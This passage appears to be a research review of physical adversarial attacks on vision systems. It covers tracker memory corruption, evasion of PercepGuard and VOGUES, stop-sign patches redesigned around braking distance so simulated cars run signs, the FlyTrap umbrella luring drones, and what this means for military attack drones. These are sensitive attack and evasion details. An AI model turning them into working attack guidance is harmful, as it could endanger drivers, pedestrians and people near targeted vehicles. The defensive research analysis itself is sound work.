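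These trackers have a different weakness because they can follow only a fixed number of objects. Bouzidi and colleagues crowded out the real objects with convincing false ones, which lowered MOTRv2's score to 29.6. An older attack that just floods the detector with false boxes worked equally well against MOTRv2, but it lowered MeMOTR's score by only 7 points in the same crowded videos. A second new attack, which corrupts the memory directly, lowered MeMOTR's score by 32 points.

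Like R, the learned memory can either block an attack or prolong it. It smooths over an isolated bad frame, but if an attack corrupts the memory itself, the error passes into every frame that follows. In one example, a single altered frame made MeMOTR drop every track, and it didn't track anyone again for about 15 frames, even though those frames were clean. A tracker like SORT makes its matches afresh in each frame, which limits how far some errors can spread.

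The attacker in these tests had full access to the model and edited the video digitally. Each attacked frame took about three seconds to compute, which is far too slow for a live feed. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated two attacks on the camera itself, one using sound to shake its stabiliser and the other using electromagnetic interference to put coloured stripes across the picture. These lowered the scores by 5 to 19 points, but nobody has yet shown the effect on these trackers with real equipment.

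### Does the object move like its label?

An attacker can change what a car looks like more easily than how it moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a defence based on this difference. It feeds the position, height and width of each box in a track, in sequence, to a small neural network trained to recognise how different kinds of road user move. The network predicts the type of object from the boxes alone, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. A patch may make the detector label a car as a person, but the box remains wide and keeps moving with the traffic.

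The network needed about five frames to reach its full accuracy. Man and colleagues equate this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but their test videos ran at five frames per second, so the five frames covered about a second of movement.

On real driving video, PercepGuard detected nearly 100 percent of attacks by people who didn't know about it, but it also raised false alarms on 5 percent of genuine tracks. That may be tolerable in a car with a dozen objects in view, but a surveillance system following 1,000 vehicles would produce about 50 false alarms.

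Man and colleagues then gave the attacker a full copy of the defence. The attacker used it to compute a patch that changed both the object's label and the shape of its boxes, for example by making a car's box tall and narrow like a pedestrian's. The defence's detection rate fell to 99 percent for the smallest patch and 86 percent for the largest, which was big enough to cover the back of most cars. When the attacker could alter everything in the scene except the sky, the rate fell to 42 percent.

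They responded by giving the network two more inputs, the speed of the camera car and the relative speed of the object. These can expose a false label because a pedestrian can't keep pace with a car at 40 miles per hour, whatever the shape of the box. Detection of the largest patch rose to 99 percent, and detection of the scene-wide attack to 97 percent. These results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the tests with speed data used simulated driving and the earlier tests used real video. Detection of the largest patch fell to 85 percent when the attacker could also falsify the camera car's speed reading.

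In a physical test, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a truck, or projected images onto the truck, and followed in a second vehicle. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at about 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

Other groups have had more mixed results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, reports an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences, and 0.81 to 0.83 for its own method. A score of 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes, which is more worrying for tracking. That attack leaves the label alone and shifts the boxes slightly, to mislead the software that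 predicts where a car will go next.

Man and colleagues suggested that their check might also detect tracker hijacking, but they didn't test it. The 4 in 400 result makes such detection doubtful, at least for small shifts. In the worked example, the hijacked track slows down and then moves slowly backwards, which real trucks also do. Muller, Man and colleagues report in *VOGUES* (2024) that attackers who know about their newer check need perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking. *FlyTrap* (2025) tests both checks against an attack on drones that follow a single target.

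Movement checks would probably be less useful to armed forces than to carmakers. PercepGuard sorts road users into a few broad groups that move differently, which Man and colleagues argue is enough for road safety. A targeting system has to tell a missile launcher from a civilian lorry, and the two may move similarly on a road. Many military targets are also parked, so they have no movement to check. Movement checks also cannot find a hidden truck, because an object that the detector misses has no track to examine.

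### When the software discards the history itself

In the 2018 Uber crash, the system lost a woman's movement history without any attacker or false box. It erased her past positions each time it changed her label, so it had on average less than a second of movement to work with.

With a rule like that, an attacker could make the system lose the track by changing the label from frame to frame, without forcing any particular false label. A test of the detector alone could easily miss this, because a pattern that produced "truck", "bus", "truck" and "other" in successive frames would have a modest per-frame success rate, and a majority vote might still come out as "truck". SORT would not lose the track in this way because it ignores labels when it matches boxes.

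Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, which removes this weakness. The change would not stop a hijacking, because the software would also preserve a false velocity. Anyone with access to a military tracker could find out whether it keeps or discards past positions without designing an adversarial patch, by replaying recorded detections with some of the labels changed and checking whether the tracks survive.

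## Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system and in production cars

The tests of tracker hijacking ended at the tracker's output. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Irvine, took published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector and tested them in a simulated car whose detector fed a tracker and a planner. They report that the car never ran an altered sign, but that it ran most of them after they redesigned the attacks around its braking distance.

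### From filmed signs to a simulated car

Wang and colleagues at Irvine looked for the attacks with the best published results against four detectors, and found three. Eykholt and colleagues had computed a set of stickers for YOLO v2 in 2018. The other two attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), together cover YOLO v3, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. None of the original teams could supply their code, so Wang's group rebuilt the stickers and FTE from the published descriptions and printed SIB from images that its designers shared. In a repeat of the 2018 outdoor test, the rebuilt stickers fooled YOLO v2 in 61 percent of frames, close to the original 63.5 percent.

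Earlier experimenters had mostly moved the camera straight towards the sign. Real stop signs stand beside the road, so the Irvine group placed theirs at the roadside and filmed along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They split this distance into nine ranges, collected at least 400 frames in each, and measured how often each detector found the sign.

The group then used those detection rates in a driving simulator. The stop sign's position is always available in the simulator, so the group used the simulator's reports in place of a detector's and deleted some at random. If the filmed sign had gone undetected in 60 percent of frames at a certain distance, the simulator dropped 60 percent of the reports at that distance. The remaining reports went to a Kalman filter tracker, then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo self-driving software, and finally to the steering and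 braking controls. The car approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times for each combination of attack and speed. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

Across the five pairings of attack and detector, the attacks succeeded in 5 to 71 percent of frames, with an average of about 45 percent, but caused no violations.

### Where the misses happened

A car moving at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of

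v² / 2a

to stop. Wang and colleagues put this at about 15 metres for 30 mph and 20 metres for 35 mph, which corresponds to hard braking at 6 metres per second squared. At 25 mph the same formula gives about 10 metres. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, it can't stop in time whatever the detector reports, so a miss there gains the attacker nothing.

The published attacks caused most of their misses much further away, where the detectors often missed ordinary, unaltered signs too. The averages below give each of the nine ranges equal weight, which reproduces the published success rates. The column for ordinary signs uses the same calculation on the group's measured detection rates for those signs.

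| Attack | Detector | Altered sign missed, average | Ordinary sign missed, average | Altered sign missed at 15–20 m | Altered sign missed at 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 71% | 66% | 65% | 24% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53% | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53% | 44% | 13% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41% | 26% | 0.3% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack with the highest reported success rate, 71 percent, made YOLO v2 miss only 5 percentage points more signs than it missed without the attack. YOLO v2 found almost no stop signs beyond 20 metres, altered or not, and those misses counted as successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the stickered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. SIB had almost no effect on Faster R-CNN, perhaps because the group's copy of that detector differed from the one SIB's designers had used.

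The car starts too far away to detect the sign and detects it more reliably as it gets closer. An attack therefore has to prevent the H consecutive detections that start a track until the car is too close to stop in time. When SIB is used against YOLO v3 at 30 mph, the car must have a track by 15 metres, but the detector still finds the sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 20 and 15 metres. The car records about seven frames over that distance at 20 frames per second. With H = 4, a setting from the group's later test, seven frames contain four consecutive detections about 86 percent of the time, and any detections from further out raise that figure.

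### Redesigning the patch around the braking distance

The original designers used expectation over transformation, which computes a pattern for many views at once, and drew the sign sizes evenly from a range. A sign 400 pixels wide therefore got as much weight as one 40 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues worked out how often each size appears to a moving car.

A sign of real width L, seen through a lens of focal length f from a distance D, has an image of size s = Lf/D. Suppose the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at constant speed v with a camera that takes η frames per second. By the time the sign has grown to size s, the camera has recorded

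F = (D₀ − Lf/s) × η/v

frames. The number of frames at each size is the derivative of this,

dF/ds = ηLf / (v s²)

which falls with the square of the size. If a sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres, it's 60 pixels wide at 20 metres and 120 at 10. The car drives 20 metres while the sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels, and only 10 metres while it grows from 60 to 120. The second stretch contains half as many frames spread over twice as many sizes, so each size appears a quarter as often. The first change to the attack was to draw sizes with a probability proportional to 1/s².

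The second change was to limit the sign sizes used in optimisation to those seen at distances that affect whether the car stops. These distances, which the group calls the system-critical range, run from the braking distance to the distance at which the detector first finds an ordinary sign. Farther away, the detector misses the sign even without a sticker. A narrower range of sizes also makes the stickers easier to compute. In a simulation-only test, stickers optimised for signs of 30 to 100 pixels caused misses in 70.5 percent of frames on average, compared with 51.9 percent for stickers optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. At 10 to 15 metres, the stickers optimised for the wider range never worked.

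They printed new signs, filmed them the same way and reran the simulations. Their method, SysAdv, changed the results as follows.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original patch | Violations, redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
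| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Weighting the sizes alone gained 20 points, and limiting the range alone gained 28. Together, the two changes gained about 70 points on average, more than the sum of their separate gains.

Speed helps the attacker because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where it looks smaller and the detector is weaker. At 25 mph, the attack has to work when the car is between 15 and 10 metres from the sign. In that range, the redesigned FTE patch fooled YOLO v5 in only 4 percent of frames and caused no violations. The 10 percent in the table comes from an extra version with a smoother pattern.

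The per-frame rates changed much less than the violations. Averaged over the three attacks and all distances, they rose from 55 to about 74 percent. Within the system-critical range, they rose from 31 to 69 percent. At 25 mph, the original stickers had a per-frame success rate of 71 percent and caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE patch for YOLO v3 had a rate of 70 percent and caused violations in four runs out of ten. The detectors differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but ranking these two attacks by per-frame rate would have put the original stickers slightly ahead.

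### How far to trust the zero

The paper's abstract concludes that the earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects". Its own later experiments support a narrower claim.

The zero result depends partly on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues tested the original FTE patch against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three trackers and two braking rates.

| Tracker settings | Original patch, gentle braking | Original patch, hard braking | Redesigned patch, gentle braking | Redesigned patch, hard braking |
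|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4, R = 6 (Apollo) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| H = 3, R = 5 (Autoware.AI) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| H = 4, R = 40 (a research tracker) | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The original patch never worked when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, but it worked in 20 to 50 percent of runs when the car braked at 3.4. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 metres by the formula above, and the patch was much more effective at that distance. The patch may not have caused all of those violations, because YOLO v5 detects an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres, and the table has no runs with an ordinary sign for comparison. The differences between trackers are too small to interpret with ten runs each.

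The group also tested an older attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. The original shirt led to a collision in about 47 percent of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in 82 percent. With the original shirt at 35 mph, the car hit the pedestrian in 60 percent of runs with YOLO v5 and in every run with YOLO v2. The original shirt did better than the original stop signs because it worked at the critical distances. Against YOLO v2, it caused misses in 86 to 96 percent of frames between 15 and 35 metres. So an attack designed without considering the driving system can still defeat one if it happens to work well at those distances.

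Ten runs is also a small sample. If an attack really succeeds a quarter of the time, there's about a 6 percent chance of seeing no success in ten attempts. Some of the zeros may also not be fair comparisons, since a test reveals little about an attack if the car runs ordinary signs too. In the table of redesigned attacks, the group left out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, explaining that they included only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. Yet their first table lists no violations for ordinary signs at any speed. The omission makes sense physically, since YOLO v2 finds an ordinary sign in only 31 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, where a car at 30 mph has to start braking.

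Dropping reports at random in each frame assumes that errors are independent, but a patch's errors tend to cluster. This assumption probably affects the results for the redesigned attacks more than for the original ones. Between 20 and 15 metres, the redesigned FTE patch caused YOLO v5 to miss the sign in 47 percent of frames. If the misses are independent, they often interrupt the four detections in a row that the tracker needs within seven frames, and the attack prevents a track about 81 percent of the time. In the simulator, the car failed to stop at the sign in 80 percent of the runs at 30 mph. But if the detector either found the sign in all seven frames or missed it in all seven, the attack would prevent a track only 47 percent of the time. The same change makes little difference for the original SIB patch, because the detector finds the sign in 90 percent of frames either way.

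The opposite holds for an established track, because clustered misses help the attacker reach R misses in a row. The group had the filmed sequences and could have avoided the assumption by replaying the detections in their original order, at least if they had filmed at driving speed.

The 2023 paper contains only simulated driving and describes the effect on real vehicles as unclear. Its attacks also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. A conference poster by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, had reported the first zeros, for the stickers and FTE, and announced plans to test on a vehicle-sized research chassis.

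### Thirty tests on four production cars

The group's next project, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, since published by the security conference NDSS), tested the sign-recognition systems in four commercially available car models from unnamed makers. These systems read signs with a camera and show them to the driver. The researchers judged success by whether the car recognised the sign, so the tests cover everything from the camera to the display but not the brakes.

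The researchers worked on the roof of a parking structure in sunshine and drove past each sign at 5 mph. They used two ordinary signs and 12 altered ones, with three runs per test. Because they did not know which neural networks the cars used, they could only try patterns that had worked on public models and hope that they transferred. Earlier papers had reported an average success rate of about 50 percent for such transfers between research models.

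On the production cars, 2 of the 30 combinations of car and attack succeeded, or 6.67 percent. Both involved stop signs and worked in all three runs, while the other 28 failed in all three. With so few successes, the true rate is uncertain, and a standard confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 22 percent. Even 22 percent is less than half the rate the earlier papers would suggest.

The two successes deserve as much attention as the 28 failures, because Wang and colleagues found the commercial system considerably more vulnerable than the research models for some functions. They couldn't inspect the system to find out why, but they suggest two possible reasons. A manufacturer may set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, which makes hiding a sign easier, or the cars on sale may still use an old model because bringing a new one into production takes so long.

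The slow speed probably also affected the results. A car at 5 mph takes six times as long to cover the same distance as one at 30 mph, so its camera takes six times as many pictures of the sign, and a hiding attack has more chances to fail. How much this matters depends on what the car does after it detects the sign once.

### A car that remembers its signs

The four cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have driven past its position, even if the camera no longer detects it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, and none of the attack papers had considered it. It resembles the reserved age R in a tracker, except that the limit is a place instead of a number of missed frames.

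In effect, the car counts a stop sign as detected if it detects one at any point during its approach, which makes hiding attacks much harder and appearing attacks easier.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers divide the approach into n stretches. Each stretch is as long as the distance the car covers in the time t that the system needs to register a sign. If hᵢ is the success rate of a hiding attack in stretch i, and aᵢ that of an appearing attack, the chances of success over the whole approach are, in simplified form,

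hiding: h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

appearing: 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

The paper calls these measures SysHA and SysAA. Suppose a car approaches from 30 metres at 30 mph and needs 0.2 seconds to register a sign. The approach lasts about 11 of these 0.2-second intervals. An attack with a 50 percent chance of success in each interval has a 0.05 percent chance of hiding a real sign throughout the approach, and a 99.95 percent chance of making a false sign appear at least once. Two attacks with the same per-frame success rate would therefore have very different effects on the driver's display. In a similar example in the paper, a 50 percent rate becomes 0 percent for hiding and 100 percent for appearing.

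The result depends heavily on t, the time the car needs to register a sign. If t is a full second, there are only about two stretches, and the same attack has a 25 percent chance of hiding a sign and a 75 percent chance of creating one. The manufacturers don't publish t, and the tests on the cars showed only that it was no more than one second, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

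They then printed the earlier attacks, filmed them outdoors and calculated both kinds of score. SIB is the most informative case because the same designers made both a hiding and an appearing version.

| SIB attack | Per-frame success | Success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, attacker knows the model | 87% | 45% |
| Hiding, attacker doesn't know the model | 39% | 12% |
| Appearing, attacker knows the model | 29% | 88% |
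| Appearing, attacker doesn't know the model | 32% | 64% |

When the attacker knows the model, the hiding attack is three times as effective as the appearing attack in single frames, but only about half as effective over the whole approach. The other two hiding attacks, the stickers and FTE, did worse, succeeding over the whole approach at most 6.6 percent of the time even with full knowledge of the model.

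The new scores also change which improvements are worth making. One team had placed a small pattern inside a larger one so that an appearing attack would work both close up and far away. In the Irvine group's reproduction, this raised the per-frame success rate from 68 to 83 percent, but success over the whole approach only from 98 to 100 percent. Defenders need to stop a hiding attack in just one stretch of the approach, but they have to stop an appearing attack in all of them.

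Memory probably explains part of the poor result on the production cars. For hiding attacks against unknown models, it lowers the average success rate from 39 to 13 percent, which is much closer to the 7 percent measured on the roof. But it can't explain the whole result, because the study also covered appearing attacks, which memory should have helped. Some of the patterns presumably didn't work on the cars' networks.

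The formulas also treat the stretches as independent, but the dispute over moving cameras gives good reason to doubt that they are. If errors were fully correlated, memory would not lower the 39 percent at all, so the true figure for hiding attacks on unknown models is probably between 13 and 39 percent. For appearing attacks, accounting for correlation lowers the score instead.

A later experiment fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a method called DiffSign on two commercial systems under real driving conditions. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" warning. The testers drove past each sign ten times and moved the car away after every run to clear its memory. The false sign showed up on the car's display in 97 percent of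 all runs. A run counted as a success if the system recognised the sign at any point, so the attack needed to work only briefly, whether or not the system remembered signs.

Wang and colleagues describe a third case, which they did not test, in which the system misclassifies one kind of sign as another. If the patch works only part of the time, the system will recognise a stop sign in one stretch of the approach and something else in the next. Even with the same patch and detector, where the attack has to succeed then depends on which label the software keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to succeed when the sign is furthest away. If newer labels replace older ones, as they might for speed limits, the attack has to succeed in the last stretch before the car passes the sign.

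### Braking points and remembered targets in military systems

The idea of a critical range also applies to any weapon that has a last moment for changing course. Suppose an attack drone dives at a truck at 40 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. It needs one second, or 40 metres of flight, to move its point of impact by 5 metres. A patch that only starts working 30 metres from the camera is too late to cause a 5-metre miss. To be useful, the patch has to work somewhere between the distance at which the drone detects the truck and the last 40 metres. The range of sizes follows the same 1/s² rule as for the stop sign, as long as the drone approaches at a steady speed.

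Surveillance from a distance usually has no equivalent of the braking point, since a detection late in the flight can be as useful as an early one. Memory matters instead. The design that Zhang and colleagues proposed in their RAND report, a shared model of all the objects in a scene, would keep a detected vehicle on record much as the cars keep a sign. Suppose drones pass over a parked missile launcher ten times, and a patch hides it on 90 percent of passes. If the passes are independent, the launcher has only a 35 percent chance of staying off the record. A decoy that fools the detector on 10 percent of passes would have a 65 percent chance of getting onto it. Ten passes on different days, from different directions and in different light, are closer to independent than ten stretches of the same road.

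Unlike a stop sign, a truck can drive away, so the system needs a rule for when to delete an old detection. Deleting detections quickly removes much of the protection against hiding attacks, but keeping them longer fills the map with vehicles that have left and decoys that nobody has checked. No public document gives any military system's rule for this.

The distances and percentages from these studies don't carry over to military systems. Every stop sign has the same shape, size and colour, stands upright and faces the traffic, so an attacker can calculate how it will look at each point of the approach. A vehicle under a drone can appear at any angle, and the attacker may not know the drone's height or lens. The cars' cameras worked in sunshine at distances of a few dozen metres. But a stop sign has less than a square metre of surface for an attacker to use, and the roof of a truck is many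 times larger.

Of these experiments, the tests on production cars come closest to a military attacker's position, because the researchers didn't know the model and couldn't adjust their patterns to it. They used patterns that others had designed for other networks. A state that captured an enemy drone could do better by trying patterns on it until one worked. The 28 failures would then be less reassuring, because the two successful attacks worked on every run, and an army needs only one such pattern, which it could paint on all its trucks.

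## FlyTrap: attacks on drones that follow a target by camera

Many consumer drones can use a camera to follow a person at a fixed distance. *FlyTrap*, a September 2025 preprint that the security conference NDSS published in February 2026, presents a patterned umbrella that draws such a drone towards whoever is holding it. Several of the Irvine researchers behind the road-sign tests also worked on *FlyTrap*. For those tests, the group had adapted other people's stop-sign patches to a car's braking distance, but it designed the umbrella for the complete drone from the start.

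### How a drone follows a person

The trackers in the earlier experiments follow many objects at once and depend on a detector to find them in every frame. A drone that follows a target usually has a single-object tracker. The user draws a box around a person on the screen, and the tracker stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new frame, it compares the picture with the template, produces several candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, and keeps the one with the highest score.

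The controller then turns, raises or lowers the drone to keep the box in the centre of the picture, and moves it forward or backward to keep the box at its original size. Most of these drones estimate distance from the box alone. As with the stop sign, size in the image is inversely proportional to distance. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 142 pixels tall at 12 metres and 113 pixels tall at 15 metres. If the person walks from 12 to 15 metres away, the drone flies forward 3 metres to restore the box's size. It would do the same if the person stood still and the tracker drew a smaller box.

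### How the umbrella pulls the drone closer

The attacker points the open umbrella at the drone and hides behind it. The pattern makes the tracker put its box, with high confidence, on a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies forward until that part looks as big as the person did at the start. The geometry in *FlyTrap* amounts to

final distance = starting distance × (size of the boxed part / size of the person)

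If the box settles on a part 30 centimetres high, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 2.1 metres. For the drone to come within half a metre, the boxed part would have to be about 7 centimetres high.

The pattern has to keep working at every distance as the drone approaches, even though the umbrella looks larger and its finer detail becomes visible. If the pattern stopped working at 6 metres and the tracker found the person again, the box would be too big and the controller would back the drone away.

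The tracker's design helps the attacker. It searches only the area around its last box, and that area shrinks with the box. In one test video, another person walked close past the attacker and the box stayed on the umbrella. The attack also depends on the high confidence score, because the controller ignores uncertain results. An attack that only hid the person would make the drone lose its target, and the operator could then select the person again.

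The researchers made two kinds of pattern. A simple pattern holds the box on one fixed area. In one case, that area came out looking like a small standing person. A progressive pattern moves the box to smaller and smaller areas as the drone approaches. The formula gives a fixed stopping distance for a fixed area, so a drone following a simple pattern normally stops before it collides.

### Video tests and flights

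The group filmed four people at six outdoor sites and tested four trackers on 25 videos. Three of the trackers were versions of SiamRPN, an established design, and the fourth was MixFormer, a newer one. Each pattern's score averages its success over a range of strict and lenient thresholds for box size and confidence, so a score of 50 percent doesn't mean that the pattern worked in half the frames.

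When the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker, the progressive pattern averaged 53.6 percent and the simple one 33.9 percent. A photograph of the target person printed on the umbrella scored 36 percent, so much of the effect may come from showing the tracker a smaller copy of its target. The computed pattern had a clearer advantage when both the person and the place were new, scoring 34 percent compared with 12.6 percent for the photograph.

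*FlyTrap* says that shrinking the box to half the umbrella's size would halve the following distance. The proof uses length, but the score measures size by area. Halving the box's area cuts its width by only 29 percent, so the distance would also fall by 29 percent.

The physical tests used three distance thresholds: 9 metres, the range of a net gun; 6 metres, the range of a known attack that shines light into a drone's cameras; and half a metre, close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella.

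| Test | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tracker, simple pattern, drone carried by hand | 6–12 m | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |
| Known tracker, progressive pattern, drone carried by hand | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, in flight | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo, in flight | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1, in flight | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

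The 100 percent results call for caution because, for safety, the drone never took off. Someone carried it towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size, which left out wind, tilt and any overshoot at speed. There were also only seven starting distances, and if they were evenly spaced, four were already within 9 metres. The last column is more informative because it shows that only the progressive pattern brought the drone within half a metre, as expected from the geometry.

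The researchers tested each commercial drone in ten real flights, without knowing what tracker it used. With so few flights, the 60 percent rate for the DJI Mini is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. In one flight, the controller's screen showed the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. The researchers caught a DJI Mini with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. They suspect the two lighter models lack the Mini's check on the tracker's state.

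Only the umbrella whose pattern resembled a standing person worked on the commercial drones. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, and neither did a pattern with similar colours, so covering the body or the umbrella's brightness probably did not cause the effect. But the researchers report no flights with an ordinary picture of a person on the umbrella. If that also worked, the attack would be more like a decoy than a computed perturbation, and an attacker would not need to know anything about any tracker.

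In footage from a 4K phone, the patterns worked well up to 20 metres, and some worked at 30 or 40. Simulations suggested that pointing the umbrella 10 degrees off target makes little difference, but that 30 degrees greatly weakens the attack. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) reports that the umbrella works in various weather and lighting conditions, though the published success rates don't separate the flights by weather or lighting.

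### The consistency checks

The group also computed patterns to get past three defences, using copies of the models involved.

PercepGuard checks whether a bounding box's movement and shape over time match the object it is supposed to contain. It raised an alarm 60.7 percent of the time against the ordinary attack, but only 2.8 percent of the time when the pattern also kept the box in a person's proportions.

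VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate detector and with the person's posture. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8 to 52.4 percent, which is still 14 times the rate for normal tracking. *FlyTrap* treats this as a success because an ordinary umbrella set off the alarm 66.3 percent of the time, and a drone that stopped following its target at every umbrella would be little use. Armed forces might accept the false alarms, since an alarm could just prompt an operator to look.

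VisionGuard checks the drone's movement for sudden changes. In a simulator it never flagged the attack, even at settings where it flagged normal following. A drone being lured in flies smoothly, much as it would behind someone walking away. The test covered only one attack sequence of about 130 frames.

Designing the patterns to get past PercepGuard or VOGUES reduced the attack's success by at most about 10 points in the video tests. But none of the flights against commercial drones used these patterns, so their performance outdoors against an unknown tracker is untested.

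*FlyTrap* identifies no ready defence. Methods for proving that a model resists attack, or training it to, mostly aim to prevent wrong labels, and a single-object tracker doesn't assign labels. Altering the image before processing does little against patterns designed to work from many views, and one method for cleaning up a tracker's input is too slow to use in flight. Measuring distance directly looks more promising. If the drone has flown 8 metres forward and a laser rangefinder shows the target 8 metres nearer, the target has not moved away, whatever the size of the tracker's box suggests.

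### AttrackZone, an earlier attack with a projector

Three years before FlyTrap, Muller, Man and colleagues attacked single-object trackers with projected light in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022). Their method, AttrackZone, finds surfaces near the target that can show a pattern, such as a wall or the back of a truck, and projects a pattern that draws the tracker's box away from the target. These trackers matched the target's appearance and did not forecast its velocity, so the 2019 hijacking method would not have worked on them.

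In the street tests, a projector cast the pattern while a camera followed a vehicle ahead. Another test hid a person from a security camera as they went through a door. Patterns prepared in advance moved the box as intended in 89 percent of cases on average, and patterns computed live did so in 80.8 percent. Most successful attacks took between 0.3 and 3 seconds. Half of the failures with prepared patterns occurred because other light, such as tail lights, washed out the projection. The rest came from changes in the scene, such as a passing car.

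The patterns also worked on trackers other than the one used to compute them, but all three trackers were variants of one design. When the Irvine group tested its patterns on more varied trackers, the simple kind scored 13.1 percent on average and the progressive kind scored 4 percent.

Muller and colleagues ran their street tests at night and say that a daytime attack would need a much more powerful projector. Open fields also offer few surfaces to project onto. The team judged success by the tracker's output on recorded video and did not use that output to steer a vehicle. The umbrella experiments added a portable object that works in daylight and, for the commercial drones, closed-loop tests in which the tracker's output steered the drone.

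### Drones that lock on for the last stretch

Hunder's *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that camera-guided attack drones in Ukraine use similar tracking to stay locked on to a target after jamming cuts the radio link. Some of these systems are installed on thousands of drones. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one that dozens of Ukrainian units use, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which takes control for the last 500 metres. But reports cited in McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* suggest that self-guiding drones are a small percentage of the millions deployed.

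Pulling such a drone closer would not help a defender, since it is already flying at its target. The drone has to hit what is in the box, so a defender would want to move the box sideways, as AttrackZone does, rather than shrink it. The umbrella is still relevant because it shows that a printed pattern can take over the target lock of a product whose tracker the attacker has never seen.

A lock can also fail without an attacker. Combat footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle and then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Either the tracker or the steering might have caused the swerve, but it is consistent with the tracker finding a better match in the debris.

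The maker of one guidance module told Kyiv Post that it can track stationary targets from 500 metres and moving ones from 150, and can lock on at up to 120 km/h. At that speed, a drone covers 500 metres in 15 seconds, 150 metres in 4.5 seconds, and the umbrella's reliable range of 20 metres in 0.6 seconds. If the drone accelerates sideways at 10 metres per second squared, as assumed earlier for the diving drone, misleading it for those last 0.6 seconds would shift its point of impact by only 1.8 metres, and it would probably still hit the truck. Misleading it from 40 metres away would shift the impact by about 7 metres.

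A larger pattern could work from further away. It would have to be 7.5 metres across to look as big at 150 metres as a one-metre umbrella does at 20. That is about the length of a truck but several times its width. A lower-resolution camera would require an even larger pattern. In 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres.

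In the FlyTrap tests, the umbrella opens after the tracker has stored its template of the target. A pattern painted on a truck in advance, like the stripes on some Russian trucks in 2026, becomes part of the template when the pilot locks on. The tests don't cover that case. To copy the umbrella attack more closely, a crew would have to notice the drone and deploy a large pattern within a few seconds.

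A thermal camera records heat, so it largely misses printed colours unless they change the surface's temperature. The maker of the TFL-1 also builds thermal cameras. Sacra's *TAF Productizes Last Mile Module*, a page for investors, describes a rival module that can lock on using thermal images.

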